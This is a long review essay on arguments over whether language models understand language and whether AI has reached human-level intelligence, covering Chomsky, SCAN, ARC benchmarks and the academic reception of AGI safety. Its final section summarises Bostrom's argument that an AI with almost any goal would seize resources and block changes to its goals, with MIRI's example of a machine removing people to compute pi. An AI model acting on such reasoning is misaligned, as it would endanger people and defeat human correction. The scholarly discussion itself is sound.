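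The essay offered no evidence that ChatGPT would misread the sentence, and gave no sign that anyone had tried it. In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that he had tried it, and that ChatGPT read the words correctly, using the context to decide whether they were a sentence or a fragment. A user of the forum MetaFilter posted a similar result, in which ChatGPT explained that John was unwilling to listen to others. These were single informal tests, and Aaronson was working at OpenAI at the time. Chomsky and colleagues had also complained that ChatGPT would not take a position on the ethics of making Mars habitable. Aaronson replied that OpenAI had trained it to avoid controversy because it was a consumer product.

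The essay also stated that these programs cannot explain the rules of English syntax. Gašper Beguš, a linguist at Berkeley, and his team asked Meta's Llama 3.1 and several versions of ChatGPT to analyse 120 complex sentences and draw the structure of each as a tree. One sentence was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which could be about a plaster cast or about getting rid of somebody. Pohl, who reported the study for the university, quotes Beguš as saying that the most advanced models can "reflect on how language is organized".

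The claim about impossible languages took longer to test. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small networks on English and on artificial variants that no human community would speak, including one with shuffled words and one whose grammar depended on counting words. The networks learned ordinary English more easily. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to more languages and found that in most cases the network learned the impossible version just as easily. This part of Chomsky's case is therefore still open, at least for small networks.

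Other linguists have found that language models make many mistakes. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) compared seven models with 400 people on short questions, and the models did no better than chance. Given that "John read to himself, Anthony and Franck", one model answered that it was impossible to be sure whether Franck was read to. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025. It made mistakes on sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound acceptable until one tries to work out what they mean. People make mistakes on these too, but they can usually see the problem once someone points it out.

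All the models in these studies are now several generations old. Samuel Bowman, then a language researcher at New York University, had warned about this problem in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). He found that researchers trying to counter hype often cited the failures of superseded systems as if they applied to current ones, or reported a model's results on questions chosen to trip it up without mentioning how it did on others. Bowman accepted that the models had serious faults, but he worried that a field which habitually understated their abilities would lose credibility and leave people unprepared for the harm more capable systems could do.

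### Language models and Chomsky's theory

Some of Chomsky's critics have argued that language models also undermine his account of human language. His school, generative linguistics, holds that children need a good deal of inborn knowledge about language to learn grammar from what they hear. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, first circulated in 2023, Piantadosi (2024) argued that the models had learned grammar with no such knowledge built in. The structure of a sentence helps determine what comes next, so a network has to learn that structure to predict text well. Piantadosi cites studies that found something close to linguists' sentence trees in the internal states of trained networks.

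He also argued that a trained model is a scientific theory of language, though one that is hard to read. He compared it with a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance r or with the square of the distance. The physicist can write a single equation that covers both cases:

F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

Gravity weakens with distance if the measurements fit best when α is close to 1, and with distance squared if they fit best when α is close to 0. Choosing the value of α therefore means choosing between the two theories. Training a language model sets billions of parameters at once, so it searches a vast range of possible theories for the one that best fits the text.

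The linguists Kodner, Payne and Heinz replied in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) that children learn from several orders of magnitude less language than language models do, and that this was the mystery Chomsky had pointed out. They thought language models reveal about as much about human language as aeroplanes do about how birds fly. They added that a scientific theory has to give explanations that people can interpret. The physicist's α meets this requirement because its two extreme values have known meanings, but nobody can yet interpret a language model's parameters in the same way.

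Some linguists closer to Chomsky have made concessions. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, wrote that generative linguists deserved Piantadosi's "ruthless" dismissal, and accepted part of his case against the claim that children hear too little to learn grammar unaided. But in a closing reply, *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling* (2025), Chesi denied that the models refute the generative approach. He likened a network's architecture, which its designers fix before training, to the inborn capacity that lets a child acquire a language. The models show that a learner can get grammar from enough text without having rules of grammar built in, which many linguists had doubted, but they do not show that children learn it that way.

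### Between parrots and minds

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and other cognitive scientists offered a way to agree with both camps. They distinguished formal linguistic competence (knowledge of a language's rules and patterns) from functional competence (the ability to use language to do things in the world). Functional competence draws on reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think. The distinction comes from neuroscience. Some people with severe brain damage lose nearly all their language but can still do arithmetic or play chess, and the brain areas that process language are largely inactive during such tasks.

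Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models had come close to mastering formal competence, while their functional competence was patchy. They thought people often wrongly assume that a system which talks well must think well, or that one which thinks badly can't really have learned language. Chomsky and colleagues came close to making the second mistake when they accused ChatGPT of "linguistic incompetence". The assessment of functional competence has dated faster than the distinction between the two kinds of competence, because developers have since trained models specifically to reason. Mahowald and colleagues were largely right to expect that progress would need something beyond word prediction.

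Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, and David Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist, reviewed the disagreement in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023). They described a field split almost evenly, as a 2022 survey of language researchers had found. To show why good test scores had not settled the question, they cited a model called BERT, which did nearly as well as people on a test of reasoning about arguments. Other researchers then noticed that words such as "not" often gave away the right answer, and when they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that there may be more than one kind of understanding, each suited to different problems. People rely on concepts and on ideas of cause and effect, which let them get by with little data, whereas a language model relies on statistical patterns too numerous for any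 person to hold in mind.

Mitchell still takes roughly this view. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that she regards AI as an "alien intelligence" and wants researchers to study it with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals. As a warning, she cites a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it.

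Others think it is a mistake to ask whether the models have minds. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans compared the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know but leaves out most of the detail, and a language model does something similar with the written record. On this view, a language model is no more an intelligent agent than a library is, and the sensible questions are about its effects on society, such as who gains and who loses.

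The comparison explains where the models' abilities come from better than it explains what the models can do with them. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and no library contained that proof. Farrell and colleagues could answer that markets also arrive at prices that no trader knew beforehand. But once a cultural technology can solve problems that none of its contributors could solve, calling it a technology no longer shows that it lacks intelligence.

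### The *Nature* commentary of 2026

In February 2026, a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a specialist in data science and philosophy argued that AI already has human-level intelligence and that the debate was over (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California San Diego, they did not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability. They pointed out that no individual person is perfect or has mastered every subject, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

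Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation, the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues claimed only the first two levels for the models of the time. They now have a good case for the third, based on mathematical results from the following months.

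Much of the commentary answers objections, and philosophers discussed several of these answers in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. One objection is that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues replied that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if things were different, which is close to what Chomsky and colleagues had demanded with their apple example. But Ali Hasan noted that this reply does not answer Searle, since the man in the room could also hand out correct answers to such questions.

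Critics also say that intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues replied that people would credit an alien who communicated only by radio with intelligence, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his. Will Conner objected that Hawking was still a living person responding to his surroundings. Daniel Story objected that humans can move about skilfully, so the definition ought to include this ability. Whether the definition does include it depends on what counts as a cognitive task. Another complaint is that language models have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues answered that an oracle that spoke only when questioned could still be intelligent. They also compared models' false statements to people's false memories, but Elisa Freschi replied that models make kinds of mistakes that people do not.

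Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, criticised the definition itself. He argued that a large enough table, with a stored answer for every possible question, could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He concluded that how an answer is produced matters as well as whether it is right. Searle made the same point with the Chinese room, and it is hard to deny in principle. It has less force against actual models, because someone would have to know every answer before filling in the table, and some answers, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, were not known.

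In a reply published in *Nature*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the psychologist Gary Marcus accused Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI. Their longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that test results are weak evidence of this because developers train models to do well on the tests. The three cite an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. This is good evidence of a difference that test scores can hide. Their treatment of mathematics has aged badly, because they explained the models' early successes as rapid recombination of existing techniques on problems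 that were sometimes merely obscure, and the Riemann hypothesis is not an obscure problem.

In another *Nature* reply, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objected that Chen and colleagues had treated both people and language models as black boxes and judged them by their outputs. He argued that only the human mind is a black box. Engineers built the models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, which in his view explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence. He would accept that a system was intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully explain what it did.

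This condition is strange, because people would fail it if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely. Vannacci also overstates what engineers know. They know the procedure that trains a model, but they understand only parts of what the trained network does. Leon Bergen, one of the commentary's four authors, says that "we do not understand why we were successful". The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic (2026), in *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, contrasts modern models with ELIZA. Weizenbaum's program lost its mystery as soon as anyone saw how it worked, but researchers who look inside modern models find about as much complexity as their behaviour would suggest.

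## What neural networks were said to lack: compositional thought and learning from few examples

Searle's argument placed no limit on what a program could do. Other critics, most of them psychologists, argued that neural networks lacked particular abilities, which researchers could test. Two of the earliest were the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Their *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* appeared in 1988, two years after Rumelhart and McClelland revived interest in networks as models of the mind.

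Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity and explained it by proposing that thoughts are built like sentences, out of separate symbols for John, Mary and loving. A mind that has these symbols and a rule for arranging them can form both thoughts. They contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book, where a traveller can memorise how to say one thing without knowing how to say another.

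Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks give no such explanation. An engineer can easily build a network that can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John. They accepted that some networks might represent both, but such a network would be systematic only because someone had happened to build or train it that way, whereas people are systematic as a matter of course. If a network were designed to behave exactly like a system of symbols and rules, they argued, the symbols and rules would explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware running them.

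This put Fodor and Pylyshyn almost directly opposite Dreyfus, who thought that rules could never produce intelligence. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) describes two replies from their opponents. Some said that people are less systematic and rule-governed than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Others built more sophisticated networks and tried to show that these did better, but the evidence remained inconclusive for about thirty years.

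### Learning to jump twice

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), the psychologist Brenden Lake and the computational linguist Marco Baroni tested the argument in a large, controlled experiment. They invented SCAN, a language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each of which the learner must translate into a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times. They trained 180 designs of recurrent network, then the dominant kind in machine translation, and tested them on commands held back from training.

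When they held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network got 99.8 per cent of them right. One network got about 93 per cent right after training on only 4 per cent of the commands. The networks therefore handled new mixtures of familiar phrases well, but they did much worse when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. After training on commands that needed at most 22 actions, the best network got 20.8 per cent right on commands that needed 24 to 48.

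In the test closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, the networks were trained on "jump" only on its own, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. A person who knows what "walk twice" and "jump" mean can work out "jump twice". The best network got 1.2 per cent of the new commands containing "jump" right. When Lake and Baroni repeated the test with "turn left" as the isolated command, the best score rose to 90.3 per cent, because many other training commands, such as "walk left", also involve turning left. Even then, the networks made strange mistakes. One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

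With 8 compound "jump" commands in its training data, the network that had done best on "jump" got 38.3 per cent of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4 per cent. Lake and Baroni took this improvement as a sign that networks generalise by accumulating cases, without extracting a rule, and suggested that this was one reason networks needed so much data.

Other researchers questioned the test or improved the networks. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not always measure the kind of generalisation it was meant to, and proposed the reverse task of working out the command from the actions. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) described a network designed to separate the arrangement of words from their meanings, which did substantially better on the "jump" test. Convolutional networks, first developed for images,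 also improved on the early scores, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors were unsystematic, so they had not fully learned any of the rules.

A large language model with no special design eventually solved SCAN. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google (2022) gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples and had it break each command into simpler ones before answering. It got at least 99 per cent right, even on the long commands. SCAN had been public for years, so it may have been in the model's training data. But memorised answers would hardly explain why the same model got only 16 per cent right when it reasoned step by step without first breaking the command up.

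### The network that practised

When Lake and Baroni returned to the question in the 2023 study, they also tested people, whose systematicity earlier arguments had mostly taken for granted. They gave 25 people 14 examples in an invented language whose "meanings" were rows of coloured circles. "Dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" meant repeating the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" was red, red, red. "Kiki" swapped the order of what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" was blue, red. Another word, "blicket", made two colours alternate, and participants had to work out that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" was blue, green, red, green. They answered 80.7 per cent of such questions correctly. Many of their mistakes came from treating every word as the name of one colour.

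The network was a small transformer, the type behind current language models. Lake and Baroni trained it by meta-learning, which means practising on many small tasks to get better at learning new ones. Each of its 100,000 practice tasks had new rules and new meanings for the words, so the network had to work out the meanings from the examples it was given rather than memorise them. After training, it scored 82.4 per cent on the task that people had done, or 100 per cent in the best training run if it always gave the answer it rated most likely. The closeness of 82.4 to people's 80.7 per cent is less impressive than the perfect score, because the training deliberately included typical human mistakes at about the human rate.

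On SCAN's "jump" test, a similar network trained by meta-learning got 99.78 per cent right, while the same design with ordinary training got less than 1 per cent. But the network trained by meta-learning failed all the long commands. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works for the general kinds of task the network has practised, but does not extend to new kinds.

The study refutes the claim that ordinary neural networks cannot be systematic. It does not quite meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation of why thinkers are systematic, since the network became systematic only through training designed for that purpose. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that no child learns from 100,000 invented languages, but they point out that children are not born with an adult's ability to combine ideas and may acquire it partly through practice. If that is right, human systematicity is also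 partly learned, and the trait Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained is not quite universal.

### Handwriting, Frostbite and falling towers

Lake also co-wrote the fullest statement of what psychologists thought neural networks lacked. With Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, he argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that people learn quickly because they don't start from nothing. Even infants expect objects to persist and not pass through each other (intuitive physics), and they see other people as having goals (intuitive psychology). People then use this knowledge to build causal models, which let them explain how something works and predict what would happen if it changed, whereas neural networks, on this view, mostly find patterns.

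They proposed two challenges. The first, the Characters Challenge, was to learn a new handwritten character from a single example. People can then recognise the character in other handwriting, draw it themselves and see which strokes make it up. In an earlier experiment by Lake, Tenenbaum and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, people who saw one example and had to find the same character among 20 were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time. A standard deep network was wrong 13.5 per cent of the time, and a network designed for comparing pairs of images was wrong 8 per cent of the time. Lake and his collaborators' own program, which modelled each character as a sequence of pen strokes, was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time. They thought this showed the value of a causal model, since the program represented how a person produces the character.

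The second challenge was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes while avoiding animals and the cold. DeepMind had trained a network called DQN to play it from the pixels on the screen. DQN had about 924 hours of play, nearly 500 times the two hours of practice given to a professional games tester, and scored less than 10 per cent of the tester's total. Improved versions reached 83 and 96 per cent, but the one with a published learning curve was still below 3.5 per cent after two hours of play. People can also switch to a new goal without further practice, such as finishing with the lowest possible score or getting as close as possible to 300 points without going over, whereas DQN would have needed retraining.

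Lake and colleagues made the same complaint about networks that did well. Facebook researchers had trained one to judge whether a tower of blocks would fall, and it did about as well as people. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 scenes to learn to make that one judgement for towers of two to four blocks. Lake and colleagues asked whether such a network would generalise beyond its training the way people's ideas of objects and forces do. They allowed that it might learn those ideas implicitly, so their claim was more about the networks of the time than about networks in general.

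Later work met part of the Frostbite challenge. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, by Weirui Ye and colleagues (2021), described EfficientZero, a system that learned a model of each game and used it to plan. After two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 Atari games was slightly above the human level, but its score on Frostbite was far below. The broader criticism has partly held up. Lake and colleagues printed a photograph of an airliner crashing that a 2015 network had captioned as a plane parked on the tarmac. Current models rarely make such mistakes, but they learned to avoid them from enormous collections of images and text, the method Lake and colleagues had contrasted with human learning.

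### Marcus's ten limits and Mitchell's four fallacies

Gary Marcus had argued since the 1990s that neural networks lack the algebra-like rules of human thought. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he broadened his criticism to ten limits of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Deep learning needed too much data, carried little over from one task to another, had no natural way to represent structures such as a clause inside a clause, and was poor at drawing inferences that a text leaves unstated. It was opaque, did not combine well with existing knowledge, could not by itself distinguish causes from correlations, and relied on the world staying much the same. Its answers were not fully trustworthy, and engineers found it hard to build dependable products with it. Marcus wanted to combine networks with symbolic AI rather than abandon them.

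Some of these limits have gone. Current models handle nested clauses and unstated implications well enough that few people would now cite them as failures. Opacity and unreliability have proved much more persistent, but they weaken the case for AGI less, because people are also opaque and make mistakes, though usually more predictable ones.

Melanie Mitchell focused more on why experts kept overestimating neural networks than on what the networks lacked. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes four fallacies. One is to treat success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, a mistake Dreyfus compared to climbing a tree to reach the moon. Another is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, when walking through a crowd or recognising a friend may be harder to automate than chess. A third is to be misled by names, as when researchers call a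 test "reading comprehension" and then conclude that a program which passes it comprehends what it reads. The last is to assume that intelligence depends only on the brain and not on the rest of the body.

Mitchell's warning about the first fallacy has proved the least accurate about what would happen. Predicting the next word looks like a narrow task, but training on it turned out to be a real step towards systems with broad abilities. The warnings about easy tasks and misleading names have held up better, as the tests of vision described below suggest.

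### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought that the field was measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he pointed out that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at one task with enough data or enough hand-written rules. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports his comparison of skill to travelling on existing roads and of intelligence to building new ones. Without the weights he attaches to different tasks, and for systems that reach the same level of skill, his definition comes to roughly this:

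intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from anything the system has practised. Priors are what it knew at the start, and experience is what it has learned since. Suppose two people begin with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten thousand. By this measure, the one who needed ten rounds is more intelligent.

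Chollet built a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on this idea. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks the solver to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas of an object, a number and a simple shape. A very easy one in this format might look like this, with letters for colours and dots for empty squares:

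```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
in         out         in         out         in         out
B B . . .  B B . . .   B B . . .  . . . . .   G G . . .  ?
B . . . R  B . . . .   . . . R R  . . . R R   . . . Y .
. . . . .  . . . . .   . . . R R  . . . R R   . . Y Y Y
```

In the first example, the blue shape stays and the red one disappears. The rule might be to keep the blue shape, the one on the left, or the larger one. In the second example, a red shape on the right stays and a blue one on the left disappears, so only the rule about size fits both. In the test grid, the yellow shape has four squares and the green one has two, so the answer is the same grid without the green shape. Neither example contains green or yellow, so a solver that had learned a rule about blue and red could not apply it here. Real ARC puzzles are usually much harder, and the solver has to get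 every square right.

The language model GPT-3 solved none of the original puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger model, solved about 5 per cent in 2024. Chollet saw this as evidence that scaling alone did not produce intelligence in his sense. Then in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation.

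A second version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. It mainly tested the ability to combine several rules at once, which is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity. The released version of o3 scored about 3 per cent, while the average person scored 60 per cent. The best entry in that year's contest reached 24 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2025), the foundation Chollet co-founded. In December 2025 the company Poetiq reached 54 per cent with software that had a language model write a program for each puzzle, run it and correct its errors. IntuitionLabs puts Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026, at between 69 and 75 per cent. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won the contest's grand prize with 91.25 per cent on hidden puzzles, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that three other teams passed 85 per cent. The winning systems ran without internet access.

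The third version replaced the grids with the games described earlier, which come with no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, reports that people could solve every game. In the spring of 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often correctly identified what a single move did but misunderstood the game as a whole. By September GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent, Claude Opus 5 30.2 and GPT-6 Astra 62.7, all relying only on their own notes. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8 with the 99.9 that Astra scored when its reasoning carried over between moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected that comparison, including in TNW's own coverage, but still called the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 "an enormous jump".

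Chollet shortened his AGI forecasts as benchmark scores improved. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years by drawing the whole field towards language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the remark in October 2026, when it no longer reflected his views well. In 2025 he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five. After Astra's results he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought the date forward again, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

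Each version of ARC has lasted less time than the one before. Sceptics can reasonably object that this partly reflects how hard people have worked on ARC. According to The Decoder, an observer pointed out that Poetiq's method was specific to the puzzles, and the company replied that its underlying system was general. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, concluded that models still reasoned well only where their knowledge was broad, and warned of new ways a test can leak into training. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) illustrates the sceptics' objection, attributing the high scores of one leading 2026 entry to many separate choices of design and training, not to any one idea. But the same system learned each ARC-AGI-3 game by guessing at its rules, testing the guesses with short bursts of moves and writing down what it had ruled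 out, which is very close to what Lake and colleagues said networks would have to do.

### Symbols after all

How Astra played is relevant to the older dispute about symbols. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for each game. One note recorded the turn and the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. When Astra could also run code, it wrote small programs for particular games, including one that modelled how patrols moved and another that checked its predictions against what happened.

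In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found this "extraordinarily vindicating", having campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. Astra did write explicit symbols and rules in its notes, which supports his view. But it scored much higher when its hidden reasoning carried over between moves, and ARC Prize could not see what form that reasoning took. The episode also supports only half of his position, because he had expected engineers to have to build the symbolic part in, and Astra seems to have learned to produce its notation through training. That conclusion is provisional because, as Marcus says himself, outsiders know little about how the system works. Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper gave no reason to expect a network to devise its own symbols, though they might have said that the network was now only the hardware.

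Marcus also doubted that the ability was robust, and predicted many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He mentioned ten tasks from a bet he had made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had completed any of them. One was to turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose into a form that a computer can check. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof comes close to that, but under the bet an AI must be able to do this for arbitrary proofs.

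### Easy questions that models still get wrong

The best evidence for the sceptics now comes from visual questions that people find trivial. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), which appeared before GPT-6 Astra, used 17 kinds of task that require looking over a picture repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Five problems of each kind and three human volunteers are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short questions ranging from reading text to following moving objects, also found that models were consistently weak at things people see without effort.

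Neither test measures how often models fail in ordinary use. But the failures fit the pattern we would expect from Mitchell's second fallacy. Claude Fable 5 ranked high on tests of reasoning and coding but solved none of the five region-counting problems, while the human volunteers solved them all.

### Whether people still learn from less

The complaint that networks need too much data appears in all of this work, and whether it still holds depends on whether one counts all the data used in training. If one does, the difference between people and networks is as large as ever. A child of thirteen has heard perhaps 100 million words, while developers train leading language models on trillions. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes the amount of data that standard deep learning requires as implausible for any animal, and offers meta-learning as one remedy. *How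 does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* cites a vision experiment in which people given fewer than ten examples of a new object learned faster than the strongest networks tested.

After that training, a model can learn some new things from very little experience. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people to master an unfamiliar game. It set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public. When its reasoning was preserved between actions, Astra used on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than that standard.

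A model's training can be compared to human evolution, which would make only its later learning comparable with a person's, but the analogy is imperfect because a human genome is far too small to hold anything like the contents of a training set. Chollet's formula counts prior knowledge as well as experience, so if a model needs trillions of words before it can learn a game quickly, those words count against it. The amount of earlier training hardly matters, however, to a user who wants the game played. Poor data efficiency has become a weak reason to doubt that language models can pick up new tasks, though it is still a good reason to doubt that they learn as children do.

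People also retain what they learn, so someone who has learned Frostbite can play it again a week later without having written anything down. Frieder's system did not change its network's connection strengths while it learned the test games. It stored what it discovered in its context and in files. Astra did much worse on the same test when it had to rely on whatever notes it chose to take.

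## How AGI and AI safety were received in academia, 2000 to 2021

By 2016, when Lake and colleagues listed what neural networks lacked, academics could write about human-level AI without embarrassment, but this was a recent change. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, told an interviewer in 2020 that talking about it in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe". He and Demis Hassabis, who had come from neuroscience, still met a good deal of eye-rolling at conferences when they co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Other evidence from the period supports Legg's account, though successful founders may overstate how much they were doubted.

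AI researchers had not exactly given up the field's original goal. But according to Brooks, the field had grown too large for anyone to follow and had split into dozens of specialisms, many with their own journals and conferences, and its published results were often narrow.

Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, tried to revive the goal of human-level AI in a 2005 article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". He wanted to replace Turing's test with an "employment test", which programs would pass by doing jobs that people are paid to do. Researchers could then measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could perform. He proposed building one system with some basic abilities and teaching it the jobs, as an employer trains new staff, rather than writing a separate program for each job. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* treats a better-known challenge,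 making coffee in a randomly chosen home, as a special case of Nilsson's test. AGI researchers later adopted Nilsson's goal as the best they could agree on.

Those researchers were few. They had held a conference every year since 2008, with about 20 papers at each, and Brooks counted 47 papers in the first ten years of their journal. One of the half-dozen main computer vision journals had published 2,080. He also counted the output of a safety group whose work he dismissed. He did not name it, but his description fits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In 18 years it had produced 93 papers, talks, chapters and reports, about as many as an average professor produces with students, and 36 of them were predictions of when AGI would arrive. Brooks was right that the community was tiny, but it had more influence than its size suggested, since Legg had belonged to it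 before he helped start DeepMind.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Sebastian Thrun. Nearly all were computer scientists, though Margaret Boden was a philosopher and cognitive scientist. The panel included none of the best-known advocates of AGI or of research on its dangers.

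After months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the association but did not think the situations were alike. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their experiments, with urgent decisions to make. AI scientists openly called their progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace", according to the chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009).

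One subgroup considered the "intelligence explosion", in which computers design more intelligent computers, which then design even better ones. The panel was sceptical about this and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report does not explain this beyond remarking on the field's slow progress.

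Yet the panel also agreed that researchers should try to understand and verify the full range of a complex system's behaviour, to minimise surprises. Some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and technical work on how likely the different versions were. Another subgroup recommended work on machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. It also wanted researchers to study malicious software that might learn about its victims, and to prepare for it before any criminal had used it. Much of this would now count as AI safety research, although the panel rejected the main reason advocates of such research gave for doing it.

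In July 2009, the chairs and six other members presented the panel's deliberations at IJCAI, a leading AI conference. That year, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig published the third edition of the field's standard textbook. It explained the intelligence explosion and cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI with no academic post, on how hard it is to design an AI that stays friendly to people. So at least one eminent researcher took the argument seriously before deep learning's great successes.

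### The reaction to *Superintelligence*

The subject reached a much wider public in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also issued warnings. Bostrom argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources, improve itself and stop people from changing its goals. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and people might interfere, so it would have a reason to take the computers and get rid of the people even if it didn't hate them.

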